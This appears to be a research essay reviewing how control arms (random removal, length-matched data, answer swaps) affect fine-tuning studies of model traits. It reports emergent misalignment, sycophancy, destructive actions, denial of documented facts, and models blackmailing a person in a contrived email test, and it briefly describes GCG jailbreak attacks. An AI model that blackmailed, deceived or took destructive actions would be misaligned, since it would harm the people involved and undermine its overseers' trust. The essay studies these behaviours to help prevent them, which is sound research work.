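Better answers are often longer, so a model might improve because its training examples teach it to write more. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) tests this for a capability, solving number puzzles. The researchers trained small models on examples of useful reasoning habits. One control left the reasoning empty, and the other filled it with meaningless placeholder tokens to match the length of the real examples. Llama 3.2 3B scored about 30% to 35% with either control, much the same as the original model, so extra length alone evidently didn't help.

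However, a placeholder can itself change a model's behavior. The paper found that training on empty reasoning made another model, Qwen 2.5 3B, stop trying the useful habits it already had. If the experimenters had compared real reasoning only with this control, the harm done by the control could have made real reasoning look more beneficial than it was. For dispositions, reusing the same answers, as in the educational set, controls for length better because it adds no strange text.

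A dataset's uniformity alone can also affect a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compares models' internal activity on the first few words of unrelated web text before and after fine-tuning. When the researchers amplified the average difference and added it to the fine-tuned model, the model wrote text resembling its training data. One model trained on risky financial advice pitched high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

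The paper's explanation is that when every example has something in common, a model can lower its loss by expecting that thing all the time. To test this, the researchers replaced the shared part of the internal activity with that of the original model:

new activity = P × (original model's activity) + (I − P) × (fine-tuned model's activity),

where P picks out the component along the average difference and I is the identity matrix, so I − P keeps the rest. For three models trained on invented facts, this made predictions of the fine-tuning data worse. For two of the three, it made predictions of ordinary web text better, as one would expect if the models had overfitted. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly weakened the traces.

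Emergent misalignment also depends on how uniform the training data is, at least on ordinary questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful chat answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer inside a code template, the rate rose to 25%. The helpful chat answers had confined the misalignment to contexts that resemble coding.

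The added examples were chat answers, so they may have worked by teaching the model how to answer chat questions. A second experiment avoids this by using recipes for both the harmful and the harmless examples. One in five recipes was for fish and contained a poison, while the rest were harmless and had no fish. GPT-4o trained on this mix gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. So even without chat examples, a model seems to learn a general disposition from uniformly bad data and a conditional one from mixed data.

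The secure-code control is as uniform as the insecure set, so uniformity alone doesn't explain the original result. But uniformity may well explain why the misalignment spread to unrelated questions. Pretraining data is never this uniform, so bad text that makes up part of a large corpus won't necessarily have the same effect.

### How a matched control can fail

A control and the slice it is matched to may have different authors, even when readers would find the two equivalent. Dubiński and colleagues tested the effect of authorship by replacing insecure code written by Claude with insecure code that GPT-4.1 wrote for the same tasks, then fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on each version. A repeat of the experiment used a slightly different method to get GPT-4.1 to write the code.

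| Training set | Author of the code | Ordinary questions | Questions with classroom wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Claude | 57.7% | 64.1% |
| Insecure | GPT-4.1 | 28.7% | 44.5% |
| Insecure, repeat | Claude | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| Insecure, repeat | GPT-4.1 | 26.2% | 29.0% |
| Educational | Claude | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Educational | GPT-4.1 | not given | 0% |
| Educational, repeat | Claude | 0.6% | 7.3% |
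| Educational, repeat | GPT-4.1 | not given | 0.05% |

In each comparison, training a model on its own code did less damage than training it on another model's code. If one model had written the insecure answers and another the secure ones, some of the difference between the arms could therefore have come from who wrote them. The safest design is to have the same model write both sets, with instructions that differ only in the suspected factor.

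The size of the authorship effect is uncertain, because the two insecure arms with Claude's code differ by 22 points. Both drew on the same source and used three seeds. They differed mainly in which tasks remained, about 4,500 in the first experiment and 5,900 in the repeat. Dubiński and colleagues kept only tasks for which GPT-4.1 produced suitable insecure code, which also changed the data in the arms with Claude's code. Matching two sets by discarding examples without a counterpart can leave both unrepresentative of the original data.

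The control data may also cause harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on examples that were appropriate in their own context. When these models were tested in contexts where the same behaviour was inappropriate, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. An experiment therefore needs the original model as a third arm, even when every control example is harmless. If the slice and its control both do damage, the difference between them will understate the harm from the slice.

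## Removing fine-tuning examples blamed for a behaviour

The researchers who studied insecure code knew which examples were bad because they had added them. More often, developers find an unwanted behaviour in a fine-tuned model and don't know which of thousands of ordinary-looking examples caused it. Training data attribution methods score each example by how much it seems to have contributed to the behaviour. To check the scores, researchers remove the highest-scoring examples, train the model again and see whether the behaviour weakens.

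It may weaken simply because the model trained on less data. Size-matched random removal tests for this by deleting the same number of examples at random. Let D be the full dataset, T the n examples with the highest scores, R a random set of n examples, and F the behaviour score after training. Then

F(D) − F(D without T) = [F(D) − F(D without R)] + [F(D without R) − F(D without T)].

The left side is the fall researchers see when they compare the filtered model with the original. The first bracket is the part of that fall that removing any n examples would produce, and the second is the part that depends on which examples they removed.

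### A test with a known cause

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested several attribution methods on a dataset where they knew which examples caused the behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chat examples. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to remove.

The simplest method was a judge, a language model that scores each example. Another was a probe, a small classifier that checks the model's internal activity for signs of the behaviour. The activation method compares the change fine-tuning made to that activity on a training example with the change it made on questions that elicit the behaviour. EK-FAC, which took the most computing time, uses gradients to estimate how much each example influenced the model's answers. The table also includes random removal and removal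 of all the finance examples.

| Method of removal | Finance examples removed | Chat examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| All finance examples | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

Random removal alone lowered misalignment by 4.8 points, about a quarter of the total. The model still trained on equal parts of finance and chat, but only half as much of each. Training on less data could matter, since Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned mainly in the later part of fine-tuning.

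Removing the examples that EK-FAC selected lowered misalignment by 6.6 points, or about a third, compared with removing nothing, but by only 1.8 points compared with removing random examples. Most of the reduction therefore can't be credited to EK-FAC's choice of examples. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so the difference between two rates has a standard error of almost 2 points, even before any variation between training runs.

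EK-FAC also removed more finance examples than the activation method did, yet it left twice as much misalignment. Either some finance examples matter much more than others, or the two training runs differed by chance. In both cases, the number of bad examples a method removes does not reliably predict how well the retrained model will behave.

The judge and the probe clearly passed the test, but the test was easy because the finance examples made up half the data and came from a single source.

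### Habits that survived the filters

Rosser and Lee's main experiment used a more realistic dataset. They took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after midtraining and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the set its developers used. To save computation, they trained only a small number of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. They call this a "speed-run" of the full fine-tuning.

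They then studied seven dispositions: using bold and other formatting, presenting both sides of a question, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each one, they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, and in another round the top 25%, then trained again from the midtrained model.

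Targeted removal generally worked no better than random removal, except for refusal. With 100 questions per habit, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so the experiment could have missed small advantages, but it would probably have detected a filter that removed most of a habit.

The most surprising result is that the model told users their feelings were valid as often as before when the researchers removed 2,500 examples at a time. Only about 50 examples (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". If those examples caused the behaviour, a method that removed them all should have reduced it much more than random removal, which would leave about 45 of them. A keyword search would remove all 50 more reliably than any of the attribution methods.

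For one habit, presenting both sides, Rosser and Lee also removed examples in steps. The habit declined as they removed more of the examples that the judge had picked, but it also declined as they removed more random ones. Without the random removals for comparison, the first decline would have looked like good evidence that the judge had found the cause.

One filter seemed to beat random removal on a habit other than refusal, apparently because the fine-tuning had failed to turn the model into an assistant. After the probe chose which examples to remove, the model cited ethical frameworks much less often, but it also behaved like the midtrained model on all the other habits. Measuring several unrelated behaviours is an easy way to catch this error, which a comparison with random removal may not reveal if the random-removal training run happens to go well.

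### Taught by the examples or already there

To see which habits depended on particular kinds of data, Rosser and Lee trained another model on the coding problems alone. It still presented both sides and leaned liberal. It bolded text and validated feelings less often than the model trained on everything, and its refusals did not increase. Coding problems contain little that could teach a model to lean liberal, so training on them probably brought out a leaning the model already had.

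The researchers suggest that midtraining had given the model one or more assistant characters, and that almost any fine-tuning on chat-style data makes it adopt one. OLMo 3's midtraining mix already includes instruction data, some of it from Tulu 3, a dataset that OLMo 3's developers later reused for fine-tuning. If the habits belong to a character the model already has, removing a few examples of one habit would do little, because thousands of other examples would still lead the model to adopt the whole character.

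Some of the measured change may also have come from the model learning to give usable answers at all. The midtrained model gave a usable answer as an assistant only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% for the speed-run model and 98% for the published one. When the researchers counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with the word "Okay", the midtrained model moved closer to the fine-tuned one on every habit. The gap disappeared for some habits, but a reasonable gap remained for bold text, refusal and validating feelings.

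Random removal may have had an effect partly because removing any examples shortens an already short fine-tuning run. The model may then become a less reliable assistant and show all of an assistant's habits less often. When Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removal tests starting from a model without midtraining, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But the models that showed less of a habit often also gave fewer usable answers, so these gains may partly reflect weaker fine-tuning.

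For refusal, the researchers also took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had blamed and added them to the coding problems. Refusals came back, and became more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. This is good evidence that the blamed examples can teach refusal. It doesn't show how well the methods picked them out, since a random quarter of the original data would also include some refusals. Adding back a random quarter would be the natural control.

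Rosser and Lee edited the training data in place to strip the bold marks, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. In a quick replication attempted with Claude's help, a commenter found that stripping the marks did reduce bold text, as long as it covered the right data and not just the coding examples. The commenter understood Rosser and Lee to have stripped the marks only from the coding examples.

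The commenter also couldn't reproduce the rate of bold before fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee's model used bold in 29% of answers before fine-tuning and 96% after, but the midtrained model in the replication already used it in 69% when given a chat template. The test questions may have differed. If 69% is closer to the truth, most of the habit came before fine-tuning, and the researchers had less of it to remove than they thought. Neither the original experiment nor the replication is thorough enough to settle whether stripping works.

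### When random removal makes a model worse

Random removal doesn't always weaken bad behaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that predicts from a fine-tuning dataset whether a model will become more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. They also used its forecasts to choose which examples to drop, and kept 756 of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset that had passed OpenAI's content filter.

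As a control for training on less data, they deleted 500 conversations at random. They measured misalignment as the increase, after fine-tuning, in how often a model picked the misaligned option on multiple-choice questions. The forecast filter gave the smallest increase on all four models, tying with a simpler filter on one. Deleting half the data gave the largest increase on three of them, larger than deleting nothing did.

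The half-size control therefore makes the filter look better than it should, because it removes about twice as much data as the filter and removing data seems to do harm here. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues make a fairer comparison by deleting 244 conversations at random, the same number as the filter removed. The table gives the average increase in misaligned choices, in percentage points.

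| Model | Nothing removed | 244 removed by the filter | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

The filter did better than random removal on the first two models but worse on GPT-4.1. It also did worse on GPT-4.1 when the researchers had the forecaster choose a second set of conversations, so one unlucky selection by the filter does not explain the reversal. A lucky random draw could still explain it if both comparisons used the same draw.

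Random removal doubled the increase on Qwen3.5-4B, which is hard to explain by the loss of a quarter of a harmless dataset. The score itself may exaggerate noise. For each kind of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues count a fall as zero before averaging, so chance variation can raise the score of a harmless dataset but can't bring it below zero. If the true change is zero and the measured change varies normally with standard deviation s, the expected score is

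s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s.

If s is 1 percentage point, noise alone would add 0.4 points, which is almost the whole gap between the last two columns for GPT-4.1. Several random draws per model would show how much of the differences in the table is due to noise.

The effects are also small. Chen and colleagues treat a shift of about half a point as too small to matter in practice, and the filter improved on the full dataset by clearly more than that only on Qwen3.5-4B. They then gave the filter more to remove by replacing 100 of the 1,000 conversations with sycophantic business advice. In that test, filtering lowered the increase by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron compared with no filtering, while deleting half the data at random didn't help.

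They also tested GPT-4.1 in long conversations, in which a model probed its behaviour and scored how concerning it was from 1 to 10. The average score was 2.91 with the forecast filter, 2.95 with no filter and 3.04 with a control that deleted half the data. Only the difference between the filter and the control was statistically significant. A researcher who compared the filter only with that control would have reported a benefit, even though training on all the data worked about as well.

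Deleting training examples at random can raise a model's capability scores almost as much as deleting those a filter selects. In *MM-DataLoop*, Peng, Ju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model that handles images and text, and tested it on five benchmarks. Removing 9,967 science questions that a verifier had flagged raised the average score by 0.49 points, to 62.95. Three random deletions of the same size gave scores of 62.93, 62.87 and 62.42, an average gain of 0.28 points, or more than half the gain from the verifier. The researchers also used the same benchmarks to guide their search through 34 versions of the data, which tends to make the best versions look better than they are.

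### Filters that beat random removal

Some experiments that include random removal for comparison do find that the choice of examples matters. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers misaligned. They then tested different ways of choosing 20% of the examples to remove, with 12 training runs for each.

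Random removal hardly changed the rate. Removing the examples ranked most influential by EK-FAC lowered it to about 40%, and removing those ranked least influential raised it to almost 55%. Both removals were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the gap of about 15 points. The results were almost the same when the researchers repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant. Removing examples from both ends of the ranking is a good design because it tests whether the scores predict harm as well as improvement.

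EK-FAC worked much better here than in Rosser and Lee's finance test, possibly because Paulo and colleagues weighted each of the model's answers by how aligned it was relative to other answers to the same question. They meant this to keep the scores from reflecting things that all the answers share, such as giving advice.

Even so, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left most of the misalignment. Every example in this dataset was bad advice, and training on a random 5% of them produced slightly more misalignment than training on the whole set. Attribution can rank such examples, but a developer would have to remove nearly all of them to fix the misalignment.

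Refusal again seems easier to trace. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied an unwanted behaviour that OLMo 2 7B learned during preference training. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it complied if the request also set a formatting rule, such as a 50-word limit.

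Xiao and Aranguri used the model's internal activity to represent the change from refusing to complying. They represented the difference between the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 preference pairs the same way, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the change. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining cut harmful responses by 63%. They compared this with retraining on the full dataset and with removing equally many random pairs, though they show the random results only in a chart. The filtered models also refused slightly more harmless requests, so a small part of the fall may come from greater general caution.

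They also swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs instead of removing them, and harmful responses fell by 78%. Swapping keeps every prompt and answer, so neither the amount of data nor its topics can explain the fall. But it also trains the model on 30,000 reversed preferences, which deletion doesn't do.

Their largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair with an answer from any of four language models. If the 20 models that wrote the answers contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the pairs, since the chance that neither answer came from the four is (16/20) × (15/19), or 63%. The right control for that result is a random removal of similar size rather than 8%.

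This success is consistent with Rosser and Lee's results, because refusal was the only behaviour they could change by filtering. Preference data may also make attribution easier. Many of the top-ranked pairs explicitly reward complying with a harmful request over refusing it, a contrast that ordinary chat examples lack.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ran the most thorough comparison with random removal. They started from the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3 and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. In other arms, they removed 20% chosen at random, by a language model judge, or by an earlier gradient method. They trained each arm with three seeds and attacked the models with GCG, which adds an optimised string of text to a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

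| Model | Full data | Random | Judge | Earlier gradient method | New gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The new method beat random removal on all four models, by 3 to 15 points. A different attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, also succeeded least often on all four models with the new method. One lucky run could not explain the same result across all four models and both attacks.

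The comparison with random removal matters most for the weaker filters. On the 8-billion-parameter model, filtering with the judge lowered attack success by 3 points relative to the full dataset, but random removal lowered it by 2, and the difference is about one standard error. On the Qwen model, random removal raised attack success by 4.3 points, so the judge looks useful by comparison, although the model trained on the data it filtered was no safer than the one trained on the full dataset.

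### What equal numbers of examples leave unmatched

A control arm that removes examples at random matches the number of examples the filter removes, but not the number of tokens. If a filter removes 20% of the examples and they are 1.5 times as long as average, it removes 30% of the tokens, while random removal takes about 20%. Even if both arms train for the same number of steps, the filtered arm has an eighth less text to learn from.

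The number of training steps can also differ slightly. Peng and colleagues report 3,162 steps for their filtered data and 3,171 for the random deletions, a gap too small to matter. Differences in example length could matter more, especially for habits such as writing long answers. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, length predicted an example's influence poorly, so it is unlikely to explain their result. Reddy and colleagues found that the removed examples were clearly shorter in 6 of 11 major subsets of Tulu 3, so their filter did not simply select by length.

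Topic is a bigger confounder in their experiment. The new gradient method removed 7.9% of one set of mathematics problems, 22.1% of a general collection of tasks and about 40% of two sets built around harmful requests. It also removed English conversations more often than those in other languages. Random removal takes about 20% of each set and each language, so the models in the two arms were trained on different mixes of subjects and languages.

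The sets built around harmful requests also contain refusals, and the method removed some of them. Its gradients may therefore partly reflect a harmful subject, whether or not the assistant complies. Some of the safety gain could come from changing how much text about such subjects the model is trained on, or from favouring longer refusals over short ones.

A stricter control would remove examples at random within each subset, at the same rates as the filter. For Reddy and colleagues' data, this would mean deleting a random 7.9% of that mathematics set, a random 22.1% of the general tasks, and so on. The experimenter could also match length and language within each subset. Any remaining advantage would depend on which examples the filter chose among similar ones.

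The same problem affects Rosser and Lee's refusal result. A filter for refusals probably removes mostly chat about sensitive subjects, while random removal also takes many coding and reasoning problems. The coding-only model showed that refusals don't increase without other kinds of data, but not whether that data must include refusal examples. An arm that removed the same number of chat examples with ordinary answers would help separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of removing chat.

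Even when topics are matched this way, deleting an example removes both its question and its answer, so their effects can't be separated. The question may matter by itself. One hypothesis in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a post about Google's Gemini models, is that certain prompts can make a model generalise strangely even when their answers are good.

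## Swapping fine-tuning answers instead of deleting them

The June 2026 post on Gemini by Google DeepMind's interpretability team separates the effect of the questions from that of the answers by keeping every prompt and replacing answers with ones from a different model. Replacing the answers to a few hundred prompts largely removed a trait, while deleting the same prompts in other runs left it almost unchanged.

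### Three traits and four sets of answers

A companion post, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), gave the team reason to look for the traits in fine-tuning data. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The scores were similar on tests of misalignment, refusal and cheating at coding tasks. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits, but cautioned that this may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

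One reader suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety might be weak. Another asked how much of the result was due to pretraining, which this comparison can't show. Reinforcement learning could also affect the result indirectly if a model already trained with it wrote some of the fine-tuning answers.

In the main experiment, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data. One arm used OLMo's original answers, which came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In the other arms, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote the answers. A model that writes training answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

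The researchers measured three dispositions:

- Date confusion is the share of 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 in which the model doubts that it is really 2026.
- Blackmail is the share of runs in which the model blackmails someone in a contrived test, where it handles a company's email and could use an affair as leverage.
- Negative emotion is a score from 0 to 10 for how distressed the model sounds when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

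The student kept its date confusion and its tendency to blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when trained on OLMo's. When Kimi or GLM was the teacher, the student's scores broadly followed the teacher's. Since the student and the prompts were the same in every arm, the answers must account for these differences. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts with OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference to it.

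### Deleting and swapping the same prompts

The researchers had a model pick out subsets of the prompts to find out which answers mattered. For 734 prompts, Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, and for 540, one of the two answers involved role-play. They did four runs for most subsets. The table shows the date confusion results for the date prompts. The blackmail results for the role-play prompts followed the same pattern.

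| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | OLMo's answers | Present |
| Deleted | OLMo's answers | Largely absent |
| OLMo's answers | Gemini's answers | Largely absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |

Write F(a, b) for the trait score when the answers to the chosen prompts come from a and all the others from b. Let G stand for Gemini, O for OLMo and ∅ for deletion. Then

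F(G, G) − F(O, G) = [F(G, G) − F(∅, G)] + [F(∅, G) − F(O, G)].

The left side is the effect of the swap, which equals the effect of deleting Gemini's answers plus the effect of adding OLMo's answers to what remains. Since deletion did almost nothing, nearly all of the swap's effect must come from the addition, so the measured effect depends on the refill.

Google DeepMind describes the chosen prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the trait. They seem sufficient, because Gemini's answers to them brought out the trait even when OLMo's data supplied all the other answers. But deleting the prompts did not remove the trait, so they are not necessary in the usual sense. Removing the trait required different answers to those prompts.

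Arthur Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026) replicated the contrast for blackmail with open models. The teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmails almost every time in this test, and the student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model that rarely does. Nemotron was trained on Gemma's answers to 20,000 prompts from the same OLMo distribution. Of these prompts, 844 seemed to involve role-play.

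| Training of the student | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| Gemma's answers to all prompts | 25.8% |
| The same, with role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same, with Qwen3.5-9B answering the role-play prompts | 8.7% |

The rate with all of Gemma's answers is an average over three seeds, whose rates ranged from 21% to 31%. Deletion therefore made no detectable difference, while the swap undid about four fifths of the increase. But the effect depends on the student model. When Conmy trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model on Gemma's answers, it blackmailed at most 1% of the time.

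Date confusion has less independent support. Conmy found none in eight Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models, but the test may have been too weak, since it also failed to detect date confusion in three newer Gemini Flash models. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post saw it in Gemma models, though not much more often than in Qwen.

In the preference data that Goodfire studied, deleting the flagged pairs worked nearly as well as reversing them, so deletion doesn't always fail where a swap succeeds. Rosser and Lee's failed removals look more like the Gemini result.

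### Is it the choice of prompts or the number?

Swapping any 734 answers might reduce date confusion a little, just because the student sees fewer of Gemini's answers. To measure this, Google DeepMind chose between the two teachers at random for each prompt and varied the share from Gemini. If q is that share and the score changes in a straight line, then

expected score = F(O, O) + q × [F(G, G) − F(O, O)].

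Date confusion changed almost in proportion to the number of answers swapped at random, so swapping a random 734 of the 10,000 answers should remove about 7% of the difference between the two full arms. Swapping the answers to the date prompts removed most of that difference, so the choice of prompts clearly matters. No other subset changed date confusion by more than its size would predict.

The random swap is the control for an answer swap, just as size-matched random removal is for a deletion. Neither control matches the topic or length of the answers.

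For blackmail, the straight line is a poor baseline because the results were noisier and a small share of Gemini's answers produced much of the trait. The curve rises steeply and then flattens, so adding 540 random Gemini answers to OLMo's data might raise blackmail well above the line, even if none involved role-play. Near the other end, where the curve is flat, swapping 540 random OLMo answers into Gemini's data should lower blackmail by even less than the line predicts. The large drop from replacing Gemini's role-play answers is therefore better evidence that role-play matters than the rise from adding them to OLMo's data.

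Almost every subset the researchers tried affected blackmail, especially when they added Gemini's answers to OLMo's data. One subset had only 89 prompts, less than 1% of the total, chosen from the WildGuardMix safety dataset because one of the teachers refused them. The researchers conclude that many parts of Gemini's data can cause blackmail. That seems right, but a fair test of any one subset would compare it with several random swaps of the same size.

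Small changes to the data can also coincide with large differences between runs. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), removing one of 1,200 training examples raised one seed's rate of destructive actions from 8.8% to 27.8%. A single unexpected result among the many blackmail runs could likewise be noise.

### Why deletion might fail

Google DeepMind lists seven hypotheses for why filtering fails. Three of them don't depend on the answers:

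- Pretraining may have fixed the trait, so that any fine-tuning data would bring it out.
- The fine-tuning prompts may leave the model's behaviour in the test situation open, so that it falls back on habits from pretraining.
- Certain prompts may make a model generalise strangely, however good the answers are.

None of these can explain date confusion or blackmail in this experiment, because changing only the answers removed both. They could still explain negative emotion, although Conmy found that the teacher affected that trait. A Qwen base model trained on Gemma 3's answers sounded more distressed than one trained on Llama's answers to the same prompts, even after adjusting for reply length. The Gemini experiment used different teachers and students, so both results could be right.

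Another hypothesis is that the student learns from its training data that it is Gemini, then adopts whatever it read about Gemini in pretraining. The researchers think a simple version of this is unlikely because the three traits responded differently to the same change of teacher. Conmy tested the idea directly by removing every answer that mentioned names such as Google or Gemma. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but sounded just as distressed.

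The researchers also argue against subliminal learning as an explanation. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The AI company Anthropic's summary of the original research reports that this happens only when the teacher and student share a base model. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not share one. Later work has weakened this argument. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) cites a case in which a teacher's sentiments passed to other model families, even after the whole dataset was paraphrased. Conmy wonders whether the filters in that research missed subtle associations, such as the one between London and rain.

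Two of the seven hypotheses remain. The first is that milder examples of the trait survive filtering and the student generalises from them. Random mixing changed date confusion smoothly, as expected if many answers each contributed a little. But stricter filtering doesn't seem to help much. When Conmy removed 1,011 of Gemma 3's 20,000 answers for any sign of negative emotion, the student's distress score was 0.68. Removing 1,988 answers, by combining several judging passes, lowered it only to 0.63. If mild examples are responsible, they must be too mild for the judges to notice.

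The other explanation is that the remaining answers imply a certain kind of assistant, and the student infers that such an assistant would also have the trait. This explains why deletion fails, since thousands of Gemini's answers still imply the same assistant. It doesn't explain the swaps by itself. When OLMo supplied the answers to the 734 date prompts, date confusion largely disappeared, even though more than 9,000 answers still came from Gemini. When Gemini answered the date prompts and OLMo answered the rest, date confusion appeared, even though most of the answers implied a different assistant. The student seems to rely on the rest of the data only when it has no direct examples to follow.

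This fits another possibility, that the swap works by adding evidence against the trait. Conmy's experiment on political censorship shows how strongly added answers can affect a model. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, actively denied documented facts on topics such as Tiananmen about 44% of the time. A small Llama base model denied about 1% of such facts before training and over 30% after training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 ordinary prompts. A classifier flagged 4 of those prompts as sensitive for China, and removing them left the denial rate at about 35%.

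Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. The student's rate rose to 48% with Qwen's answers to these prompts and fell to about 5% with honest answers from Gemma 3. Nothing had been removed, so the honest answers alone caused this fall. If a researcher had started with Qwen's answers to all 20,660 prompts and replaced the 660 about China with Gemma's, the rate would have fallen from 48% to about 5%. Most of that fall would have come from adding honest answers, since leaving out the 660 prompts gives a rate above 30%.

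The results for the other teachers fit all three explanations. Replacing every answer can't separate them, because a teacher without the trait leaves fewer mild examples, implies a different assistant and supplies good examples all at once. The scores are evidence against students simply copying their teacher's rate, since teachers doubted the date more than their students did but blackmailed less. Google DeepMind suggests that students pick up a readiness to role-play, which then leads to blackmail in a test that reads like a story. This would explain why role-play answers matter even if they contain no blackmail.

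### What a swap changes besides the trait

Swapping answers avoids the changes in prompts and number of examples that deletion causes. But it changes almost everything about the answers, including their length, reasoning style, formatting, accuracy and the teacher's other habits.

An unfamiliar style can also make the student less capable. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively concludes that another model's answers can push a student into a way of reasoning that it uses badly. This matters for the blackmail test, because a model has to notice the opportunity before it can take it:

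blackmail rate = P(recognises the opportunity) × P(blackmails, given that it recognises it).

The finished OLMo model almost never recognised the opportunity for blackmail. Google DeepMind cautions that it probably avoided blackmail because it wasn't capable enough, so its low rate is poor evidence of a better disposition. Gemini 3 Flash trained on OLMo's answers is better evidence, because it recognised the opportunity only slightly less often than when trained on other teachers' answers, and blackmailed least often when it did. The full swap therefore seems to have changed Gemini's disposition as well as its ability.

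### The missing arm

A better control would keep the teacher and remove the trait. Gemini 3.1 Pro would answer the 734 date prompts again, this time accepting the dates as real. The researchers could request this in an instruction and drop the instruction before training, or sample several answers and keep one that expresses no doubt. If G′ stands for these clean answers, the effect of the original swap splits into

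F(G, G) − F(O, G) = [F(G, G) − F(G′, G)] + [F(G′, G) − F(O, G)].

G and G′ compare doubting and accepting answers from the same teacher. Comparing G′ with O shows the effect of every other difference between Gemini's and OLMo's answers. If clean Gemini answers removed date confusion as effectively as OLMo's did, differences in style would be an unlikely explanation. The role-play prompts would need two versions, one in which Gemini plays the part but behaves well and one in which it answers without taking on the part. Comparing them would test whether role-play itself leads to blackmail.

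The content of the clean answers matters too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave, similar to the ones in their tests. Training on answers in which the assistant didn't misbehave lowered misalignment from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also tended to reason about ethics lowered it to about 3%. A clean answer that argues against the trait is therefore a much stronger addition than one that simply lacks it, and the missing arm should use answers that simply lack it.

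Even an answer with no objectionable content may pass on traits of the teacher model that wrote it. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained some versions of Qwen3-32B to avoid harm to people when doing so conflicts with a business goal, and others to accept the harm. They then had each version answer the same science and mathematics questions, using only questions that every version could answer correctly. They trained student models from other model families on these answers and tested them on new dilemmas. One student, Granite 4.1 8B, avoided the harmful action 52% of the time after training on the harm-avoiding teacher's answers and 28% after training on the harm-accepting teacher's.

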